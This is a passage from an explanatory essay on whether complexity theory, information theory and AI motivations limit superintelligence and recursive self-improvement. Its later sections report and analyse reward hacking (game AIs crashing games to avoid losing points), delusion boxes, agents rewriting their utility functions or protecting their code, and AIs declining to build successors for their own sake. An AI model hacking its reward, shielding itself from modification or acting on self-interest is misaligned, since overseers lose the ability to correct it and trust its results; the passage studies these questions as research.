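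We should check whether a proof claimed to rule out superintelligent AI would also rule out something that already exists. If it would, either the proof contains an error or its definitions do not describe the real problem, even if we have not yet found the mistake.

The brightness task stays easy however large the images get, yet the proof would rule it out at every size. This counts against one reply open to van Rooij and colleagues, who think that benchmark performance is a poor guide to how human-like a system is. They could answer that today's systems succeed only in simple situations, and that the theorem is about what happens as n grows. But the proof uses no fact about people, so it cannot show that human behaviour in particular becomes hard to learn.

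In a later article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) still treat the theorem as established. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

### Obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy has not shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and says so. A better proof might still succeed, but it would have to overcome three obstacles.

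One is to define human-like behaviour precisely enough for a mathematician to reason about it. An informal description of D will not do, because a reduction has to connect a known hard problem to this exact distribution. Guerzhoy notes that both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij stress that D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate the samples. But this restriction still allows distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce, and human behaviour has far more structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

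Another way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random. However, people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and the task may be much easier to learn if the data include their working, or unnatural if the data leave it out. Nobody without the key can learn to predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, but this has little to do with whether a machine can be intelligent. The algorithms people carry out may also all be well known, in which case a learner could find the code for them in its training data. The proof would have to identify behaviour that is both unlearnable and of some interest.

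The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. There are eight strings of three binary digits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible yes-or-no rules about them. After a learner has seen the right answers for seven strings, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. A learner with no preference between rules can only guess. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this by showing that no learner is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem. But a learner with a suitable bias can do very well on a particular problem. Convolutional neural networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. A proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable would probably have to show that no learner can have a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy grants that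 we may never find such a bias, but knows of no proof that we can't.

### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy argues that the existence of human minds is a problem for anyone who thinks that producing them is intractable. If people are entirely physical, then a physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If that task is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. The second possibility is not absurd, since only planets where such an event happened would have observers. But Guerzhoy thinks that if we have to choose, it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists already do. A sceptic about AI who assumes P ≠ NP may therefore be assuming part of what they want to prove.

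Another explanation is that evolution had to solve only one case of a fixed size, whereas "intractable" describes a whole family of problems as they get larger. That case may have been feasible even if the general problem is NP-hard. But AI developers also need to succeed only once, so this explanation removes the barrier too.

The argument from evolution is strongest against the claim that no feasible process can produce a human-level mind. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to that claim when they allow Ingenia any method. The argument does not show that Ingenia's task is feasible, because evolution did not imitate a record of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and an immense number of organisms. Engineers have far less time, but they can plan ahead and study existing human minds. It is not known how these differences balance out, or how much harder it is to go beyond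 the human level, which evolution on Earth has not done.

### Whether hard problems cap every intelligence

A looser argument relies on the difficulty of particular tasks rather than on a theorem about learning. Planning, scheduling and many other useful tasks are NP-hard, so perhaps no mind can get much better at them than people are. The forum post *The Complexity Cliff* argues that a superintelligence could not "think harder" to get past such problems and that fast self-improvement would therefore stall. A 2025 essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed treats this as good for safety, since naturally occurring hard problems would limit an AI just as they limit people.

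There is some truth in this. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, then a trillion steps, or about 2⁴⁰, are enough to solve problems up to about size 40. A thousand times as much computing power multiplies the number of steps by about 2¹⁰, which raises the solvable size by only about 10. Extra computing power helps much more with problems that take a polynomial number of steps.

| Steps needed | Largest size with 10¹² steps | Largest size with 10¹⁵ steps |
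|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 million | about 32 million |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | about 40 | about 50 |

However, the table assumes that the method stays the same. With a method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps, the original computer could solve problems up to about size 290. This method is still exponential, but it helps far more than the extra hardware did. We would expect a more intelligent system to be good at finding better methods.

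Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the looser argument as a chain of premises. It lists the premises that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, that such tasks are solvable only when they are small, that the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, that it will gain only slightly more by doing so, and that these small gains will never add up to much. The conclusion requires every premise, and Gwern considers each one doubtful or false.

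Hardness results usually concern methods that always find the exact best answer, even in the worst case. In practice, a nearly optimal answer is often good enough. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet Gwern reports that researchers have found the exact shortest route for as many as 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Many real cases are also much easier than the worst one. A planning program solved a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, although trying every possibility is already hopeless with 300 variables.

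A learning system can also get around the difficulty by using probabilities for whatever it cannot calculate. Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), suggests that machine learning handles data from very complex processes this way, because the learner uses a distribution that it can compute. Similarly, a weather forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain without tracking every movement of the air.

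Changing the problem is sometimes easier than solving it. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which may navigate worse than people until someone paints lines or puts barcodes on the floor.

The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics need not fear for their jobs, and gave chess and Go as examples of what AI was already good at. Gwern points out that the Go example undermines the argument, since Go generalized to boards of any size is hard in the same sense, and possibly harder than anything in NP. Programs cannot play Go perfectly, but they easily beat people, who play it even less perfectly.

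The same applies to superintelligence generally, because it only has to exceed human performance, not the limits of computation. If P ≠ NP holds back computers, it plausibly holds back brains too. In a passage Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that robots wouldn't need a fast method for every NP problem to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

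A modest lead on each task can also add up to a large one over several tasks. Gwern's example uses chess ratings from 2016, when the program Komodo was rated 3358 and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. Based on these ratings, Komodo should score about 94% against Carlsen. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time.

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against runaway self-improvement. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer. Gwern answers that this cannot be literally right, because the AI could easily copy itself and get a system just as intelligent. Naam may have meant that each further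 gain requires more computing than the last. If so, growth slows when the amount of computing is fixed, but not necessarily when the AI acquires or builds more hardware. At most, the argument limits the pace of self-improvement.

Cryptography is the strongest example of hard problems limiting what an AI could do, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases and not just in the worst case. If they have chosen well, even a superintelligence could not break a good cipher by calculation. But it might be able to get around the encryption without solving the mathematics. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, such as planting bugs in computers on their way to customers, stealing keys, and exploiting faults in software. And a system that cannot break a cipher can still be superintelligent, since people cannot break it either.

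### Bounds that nobody has proved

Many supposed limits in complexity theory are conjectures, and experts' confidence in them is not proof. For example, the method children learn at school for multiplying two n-digit whole numbers takes about n² steps. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, but a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, soon found one that did. Later methods reduced the number of steps to about n log n, which most experts thought was the limit.

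On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. An October note on the algorithm by the mathematician David Harvey confirms that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible, but nobody had proved it.

The improvement is too small to show that hard problems in general are about to become easy. Computer scientists also have many more reasons to believe that P ≠ NP than they had to believe in the n log n bound, so the failure of that bound is only weak evidence against P ≠ NP. But a barrier theorem that assumes P ≠ NP is only as certain as that assumption.

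A proved bound applies only to the methods that its proof covers. For example, sorting n items by comparing them in pairs takes at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case. The items could be in any of n! orders, and a comparison has only two outcomes, so in the worst case it eliminates at most half of the orders that remain. The bound doesn't apply to a program that sorts whole numbers of limited length by putting them into piles by their last digit, then by the next, and so on. This program never compares two numbers, and the number of steps it takes is proportional to n.

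## Information limits on systems that train themselves

A better algorithm lets a system do more with what it already knows, but it does not supply new facts. Some people therefore argue that a closed system, one that learns only from itself, cannot make itself smarter no matter how fast it computes. Two ideas from information theory seem to support this argument.

### Complexity and data processing

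The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program will print it. The measure depends slightly on the programming language, and no program can calculate it for every string. Programs are strings too, so they also have a Kolmogorov complexity.

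The data-processing inequality concerns what one thing can tell us about another. Let M be some fact about the world, let X be our data, and let I(M; X) be the average number of bits of information that X gives about M. If we calculate Z from X without looking at the world again, then

I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; X)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a witness, who is right 90% of the time, reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. However long we analyse the report, we can't guess the result correctly more than 90% of the time without another witness.

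The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* counts the argument from complexity among the Gödel-inspired challenges to self-improving minds. As with Gödel's theorems, the mathematics is sound, but it is hard to derive a limit on intelligence from it.

### The bootstrap fallacy

The suspicion is much older than language models. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that critics had come to use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit. Past experience supported the critics. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a field of research, but for half a century every learning program had stalled at a disappointing level. The best-known cases were Douglas Lenat's AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb.

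Critics also argued that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind, and that people don't experience runaway growth in their own intelligence. Another argument was that fast learning requires a strong inductive bias, which makes a learner less general, so any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited.

Hall answered that these arguments generalise from brains and programs that may have been below the necessary level. One counterexample is evolution, which also searches for better designs. By the critics' reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall found science the most convincing example. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but Hall saw no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that does the work of the whole community.

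But neither evolution nor science is a closed system. The environment eliminates organisms that do badly in it, and experiments refute theories. Hall's examples are good evidence that improvement can continue for a very long time with correction from outside, but they don't show what happens without it.

Hall also appealed to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. It gives every program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted average. Given enough data, it will find any pattern that a program can generate. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations, and concluded that no theorem could rule out progress beyond a fixed level. That is probably right in principle, but the computation needed for each better approximation might rise very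 steeply.

### Programs that write more complex programs

In 2008 Matt Mahoney asked a mailing list for a working model of recursive self-improvement. His post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, lists arguments on both sides. One argument against is that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity.

Taken literally, this is false. A reply from McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. The first machine therefore has infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some of its descendants must be more complex than it is.

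The increase is tiny, however. To describe the nth machine, we need only describe the first one and state n, which takes about log₂ n bits. A billion generations therefore add about 30 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store four characters of text, plus a small overhead.

Mahoney proved a limit on how much complexity self-improving programs can gain. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the proof's setting as an infinite sequence of programs, each of which outputs the next and scores higher than the one before on some fixed goal. The complexity gained by the nth program is at most of order log n, from which Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

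The bound is correct, but Mahoney's programs receive no outside data. In the same 2008 post, he estimated that people can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge, although their genes contain only about 10⁷. By those figures, at least 99% of what a person can know comes from outside the genes. An AI system with a camera or an internet connection can also learn from outside data.

Complexity is also a poor measure of ability. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is short enough for a student to write, but far too slow to use. A file of random numbers can be very complex and still useless. The forum comment *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* adds that a universal program, which can run any other program given to it as data, has a fixed complexity. A system might already be able to simulate its successor, but the successor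 could do the same work much faster. Mahoney's bound therefore limits how much information a closed system can add to its own description, but a system can become far more capable without adding much.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

In 2006, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result that connects complexity more directly with ability. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* examines whether a simple program could learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s up to some high complexity n. To learn a sequence, a predictor must eventually stop making mistakes on it.

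Legg's proof is another diagonal argument. For any predictor p, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier bits, so p is wrong every time. The sequence is hardly more complex than p, because a program can generate it by running p and flipping each prediction. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, so p must have a complexity of nearly n, however much data and computing power it has.

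A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever. Legg's theorem is a worst-case result about predictors that must succeed on *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A person would face the same limit if a program could reproduce their thinking, and nothing suggests that science or engineering depends on sequences designed to make a particular predictor fail.

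Together, the theorem and Mahoney's bound imply that a simple closed program cannot turn itself into a predictor that learns everything up to a high level of complexity, because it would have to get most of the complexity it needed from outside.

### Arguments from self-understanding

Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, collects several more obstacles. One is the "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have lifted himself by his own hair. Perhaps every system is too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. A system that could analyse itself at first might also lose that ability as it grew. Yampolskiy adds that a full model of the system would take up all its memory, leaving no room for the results.

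A system can still improve without a complete model of itself. It can change one part and test the result, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve some problem, and then rewrites itself so that it can. Since R did the rewriting, we could count it as part of R's solution. R could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

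The argument uses "able" in two senses. If the word covers everything R might do after any amount of rewriting, then R was able to solve the problem from the start, and self-improvement only turns that potential into a usable skill. If it means what R can do with its present code, there is no contradiction. The same argument would also prove that no program can train itself from beginner to champion at chess, but AlphaZero did.

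Mahoney's post argues informally that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. But people who build chess programs lose to them, and can tell which of two programs is better by having them play each other.

### A model that imitates itself

Zenil's January 2026 paper applies information theory to how language models learn. Let P be the true distribution of the data, such as human-written text, and let Qₜ be the model's distribution after t rounds of training. In each round, a share αₜ of the training data comes from P and the rest comes from the model.

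Language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model's probabilities fit the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best possible fit is the distribution of the training data itself, so

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

If αₜ is zero, Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ. A model that writes "colour" 70% of the time and "color" 30% will keep the same split after training on an unlimited amount of its own writing, getting neither worse nor better.

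With a limited supply, it does become worse. Suppose the model trains on only 100 of its own outputs, and 74 of them happen to say "colour". The new model uses that spelling 74% of the time, and nothing pulls it back towards 70%. We can measure the model's diversity by the chance that two of its outputs differ:

V = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible outputs. In the example, V starts at 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Each round with N samples multiplies V, on average, by 1 − 1/N. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the diversity is left after 100 rounds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If this continues, the model will eventually use only one spelling. There is a 70% chance that it will be "colour", and the result has nothing to do with which spelling is better.

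Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Its speed depends heavily on the number of samples. With a million samples a round, 99.99% of the diversity remains after 100 rounds. If the system starts with 100 samples and doubles the number each round, it keeps about 98% forever. But preserving diversity doesn't improve the model, because training it to imitate its own outputs doesn't favor good outputs over bad ones.

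### How much outside data is enough

The same equation shows how outside data corrects the model. Each round multiplies the difference between the model and the truth by 1 − αₜ. If 10% of each round's data comes from outside, less than a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds.

The share of outside data can even fall towards zero. Suppose it is 1/(t + 2), starting at t = 0, so that it goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The error left after n rounds is then

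1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which also falls towards zero. If the share is 1/(t + 2)² instead, it goes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the model never fully recovers.

| Rounds | Error left with share 1/(t + 2) | Error left with share 1/(t + 2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The sum of the shares in the middle column grows without limit over time, but the sum in the last column never exceeds about 0.65. In that case, the outside world has only a limited influence on the model, and half the original error remains forever.

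These figures assume unlimited samples in each round. With limited samples, an outside share of 1/(t + 2) still prevents collapse if the number of samples grows as (t + 2)². The number of outside examples in a round is then about t + 2, which rises even as their share falls. A developer could therefore use an ever larger proportion of machine-made data without collapse, but would still need more outside data each round.

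### The January paper and the September revision

In the January version, Zenil treated a share of outside data that shrinks toward zero as enough to cause collapse. In the September 2026 revision, Zenil and colleagues call the earlier conditions too strong and give the share 1/(t + 2) as a counterexample. They now see the danger as "epistemic closure", in which a system's proposals, training targets and tests increasingly come from the system itself. A highly autonomous system can avoid this if it keeps running experiments or using independent checks.

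The revision also changes the proposed solution. In January, Zenil argued that methods that search for short programs to explain the data could escape the data-processing inequality and keep a model close to the truth even as outside data ran out. A preference for short programs can help a learner, but it is an inductive bias that the designer chose in advance, and it contains no new observations of the world. The revision now says that the inequality applies to these methods too, and that a neural network might learn to do the same kind of search internally.

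The first version reached a wider public as a much stronger claim. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* discusses a blog post entitled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", which claimed that recursive self-improvement in language models was mathematically impossible and "a one-way ticket to model collapse". Web Directions points out that Zenil's paper describes the result as conditional. Web Directions also calls the closed loop "a system nobody is building", which is a fair description of how leading developers work, although some train models on large amounts of machine-made text.

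What the mathematics blocks is one route, in which a model learns only to imitate its own unfiltered output.

### Self-play, program tests and proof checkers

A program that checks a model's answers can supply an external training signal, even if the model writes every example. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly in 20 of 100 attempts. If it trains on all 100, it will still be right about 20% of the time. But if a program runs the attempts and keeps only the 20 that work, the model trains only on correct solutions. How much the model improves depends on how well what it learns carries over to other problems.

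Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. In self-play, the rules of the game determine who has won, and the system can't change them. AlphaZero, for example, could not change the definition of checkmate.

In his January paper, Zenil accepted that self-play works in games but objected that no perfect checker exists for open-ended subjects such as language or the physical world. That is true, but a checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the example above, a checker that wrongly accepted a random 5% of bad solutions would pass 20 correct solutions and about 4 wrong ones, so about 83% of the examples the model learned from would be correct.

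### Information that a system cannot yet use

AlphaZero also shows why the data-processing inequality is a weaker barrier than it seems. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so in information-theoretic terms, training added no information beyond what the rules implied. Yet AlphaZero went from playing random moves to beating the best players in the world.

As a simpler example, the number 10,403 is the product of two primes, and the number itself contains all the information needed to find them. Most people still have to do some work to find that the primes are 101 and 103. The inequality limits how much information there is about something outside the calculation, but it doesn't determine how much of that information a system can use in limited time. A system that thinks for longer or finds a better method can learn a great deal from data it already has.

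Zenil and colleagues tested this with 48 hidden programs, each generating a sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictors saw only the first 16 bits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Another method searched a list of 11,250 candidate programs and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the data. Its accuracy rose to 75% as the search extended to longer programs, although the data stayed the same. The list was certain to contain the right program, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the network. The experiment still shows that extra computation can improve predictions from fixed data when the learner has a suitable inductive bias.

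A second experiment started with 8 bits from each hidden program and added one bit in each of 14 rounds. The three versions differed in where the new bit came from:

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Hidden programs found |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true sequence, at the position the system was least sure of | 100% | 48 of 48 |

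All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so the closed system had no internal sign that anything was wrong. The system that chose its own questions also found the answer sooner, in about 5 rounds on average, compared with about 7 for random questions. This suggests that self-improvement could compound, because a more capable system can choose more informative experiments, and their results can make it more capable again.

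The revision also reports tests of whether 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), approximate Solomonoff induction. The tests compared the models' predictions of digit sequences with those of a simple statistical method. A mixture of predictors that gives this method a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. On their worst sequences of 24 digits, the language models fell between 4.5 and 128 bits behind. But the 3.32-bit limit depends on the 10% weight, and over longer sequences three of the models settled at a roughly constant number of bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight would. The results count against the claim that these models are close to ideal predictors, but don't bear on whether a system that contains such a model can improve with the help of tests and experiments.

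### When the evaluator has to improve too

Once a system passes every item on a fixed test, the test can't show whether the next version is better. Training against an imperfect test can also raise the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. To keep improving, the system therefore needs harder tests, and it may eventually have to design them itself.

The model's own mistakes can then get into the tests. For example, the model that solves a problem in 20 of 100 attempts might also give, in 4 attempts, a kind of wrong answer that the checker always accepts. After one round, about 83% of the model's answers would be correct and 17% would be of this wrong kind. Further rounds would change nothing, because the checker would now accept everything the model produces. If the checker is itself a learned model that scores these wrong answers slightly higher than correct ones,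 they will gradually replace the correct ones.

Using several models does not necessarily help. Zenil argues in the January paper that models that learn only from one another will converge on a consensus and reinforce any errors they share. In the September measurements, departures from the reference predictors were more alike between models of the same family (average correlation 0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). Zenil and colleagues call this finding exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that a model can independently evaluate another from the same family.

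Yampolskiy raises the problem of what to measure. If one version of a system is better at chess and another at poker, someone has to decide which is more intelligent. There is also no well-established test for intelligence far above the human level. A system could be judged by its performance on a wide range of tasks, but the choice of tasks would still affect the result.

In many subjects, however, the judge doesn't need to be as clever as the system. A small program can check a proof that no human could have found, a load test can show whether a bridge holds, and forecasts can be compared with what happens. Over the centuries, scientists have replaced nearly all of their instruments and many of their standards of evidence. They could do this safely because they never replaced everything at once, and because experiments and observations kept producing results they had not chosen. Zenil and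 colleagues recommend something similar for AI, where a system may revise its tests as long as each revision is subject to some check that the system has not rewritten at the same time.

Systems would find it hardest to train themselves on problems where the answer comes slowly or never. A system can test a faster sorting program in a second, but it may take years to find out whether a drug is safe or an economic policy has worked, and people may never agree on whether a philosophical argument is right. A system that improves very quickly at programming could therefore still improve slowly in these subjects. That would limit how fast it could progress towards superintelligence, but the better it could predict the slow results from quicker experiments, the weaker this limit would be.

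## Agents that would decline to improve themselves

A system with good data and a reliable evaluator might be able to improve itself but decline to. It might find an easier way to satisfy its goals, or expect a more capable successor to work against them. Whether such motives could stop self-improvement depends on what the system values and how it makes decisions.

### The Lebowski theorem

In April 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". A reward function scores a system's results, and developers train many AI systems by adjusting them to score higher. Bach called the remark the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, the tweet was a joking reply to the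 philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips.

The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that an AI clever enough to kill everyone to make more paper clips could more easily bribe someone to change its code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or aim gamma rays at the memory that holds its score.

Despite its name, this is a conjecture. Bach gave no proof and did not define "harder" or "hacking". The claim also assumes that the AI values a high score more than the results the score is meant to measure, and that it prefers whatever takes less effort. A chess program has a reason to overwrite a number in its memory only if it values having a large number there rather than checkmate. Many people likewise know of drugs that would give them more pleasure than their work does, and choose not to take them.

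The conjecture starts from a superintelligence that already exists, so it can't rule one out. It could block a route to superintelligence only if systems got stuck hacking their scores before they got there. Real systems do exploit flaws in their scoring. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the law professor Salib (2024), describes game-playing AIs that lost points for being killed and learned to crash the game when they were about to lose. It also mentions a list of 83 such failures kept by the AI company DeepMind. But developers who notice the problem can correct the score, discard the system and train another, so score hacking wastes some of their work without necessarily stopping it.

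### Agents that can delude themselves

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the question more formally. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to replace real observations with false ones. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value.

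| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently, because it learns little from its own fictions |

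For the reward-seeking agent, let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Trying the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets the full reward if the box exists. Not trying it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns half the maximum reward, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 90%, it may hold out until it is about 91% sure.

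Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", some of which are not rigorous proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent is still a good reason to doubt that the Lebowski theorem holds for every design.

They also considered what happens if the environment can alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to keep its code intact. Unlike Bach's AI, which sounds lazy, this agent has to keep protecting itself for as long as it wants the false rewards, and it might well want to become more capable to do that.

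### When an agent keeps its goals

An agent might also tamper with its goals directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug in the interface. By typing a certain command, the AI can replace its utility function, which scores outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum score of 1.

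Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that changing itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how it would act after the change.

Suppose that a win scores 1, that the AI wins 60% of its games, and that each game counts for 90% as much as the one before. Its expected total is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. If it rewrites its utility function, it will stop trying and win only 5% of its games. The three agents would compare the options like this:

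| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent has no preference either way, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone, and Everitt and colleagues prove that any change it makes to itself will leave its actions just as good by its original standard. An agent therefore keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by the goals it has now. Such an agent can keep its goals and still improve itself by making changes that save computing time.

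This theorem does not cover false observations. If the realistic agent's utility is just the reward it receives, it might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model of the world and calculates utility from that model instead of from its observations. It then has no reason to fake a win, because its model includes the fakery. Hibbard also proved that the agent will not choose to change its utility function.

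The remedy requires an accurate model. But *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems first. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if each choice can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before (0.9 in the chess example). In the worst case, and up to a constant factor, the value lost from step t onwards is

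min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose about 0.1 by step 23, about 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. The agent allows these losses because it heavily discounts the distant future. A change that ruins everything from step 67 onwards lowers present value by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's margin of error.

Slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent has these flaws but chooses perfectly, its misalignment does not grow over time. They also assume that nobody steps in to correct the agent. Their result gives an agent reason to be careful about changing itself, but an agent that has lost its original goals may be just as capable as before.

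### Refusing to build a successor

Many writers expect AI systems to try to improve themselves because greater ability helps with almost any goal. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," according to *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Salib argues that the usual case for AI risk also gives AIs a reason not to improve themselves. The case rests on three premises: a highly capable AI could have any goal, almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and it is hard to give an AI the goals one intends (the alignment problem). If these premises imply that a more capable AI would be dangerous to people, they also imply that it would be dangerous to the AI that builds it. Salib writes of AIs that "fear" their successors, but the argument only requires that they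 act as if they do.

Suppose an AI gives its own goal to a more capable successor, so that each values only the paper clips it makes itself. The two then become rivals for metal. Even if they shared a reward function, they might learn different goals from it. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. Its successor may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead.

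Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In an experiment Salib describes, they rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce, then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor. Salib considers all six possible orders and finds the one just given by far the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would wait to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human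 level, "at least if AIs have their way". This would slow progress only until somebody solved the alignment problem.

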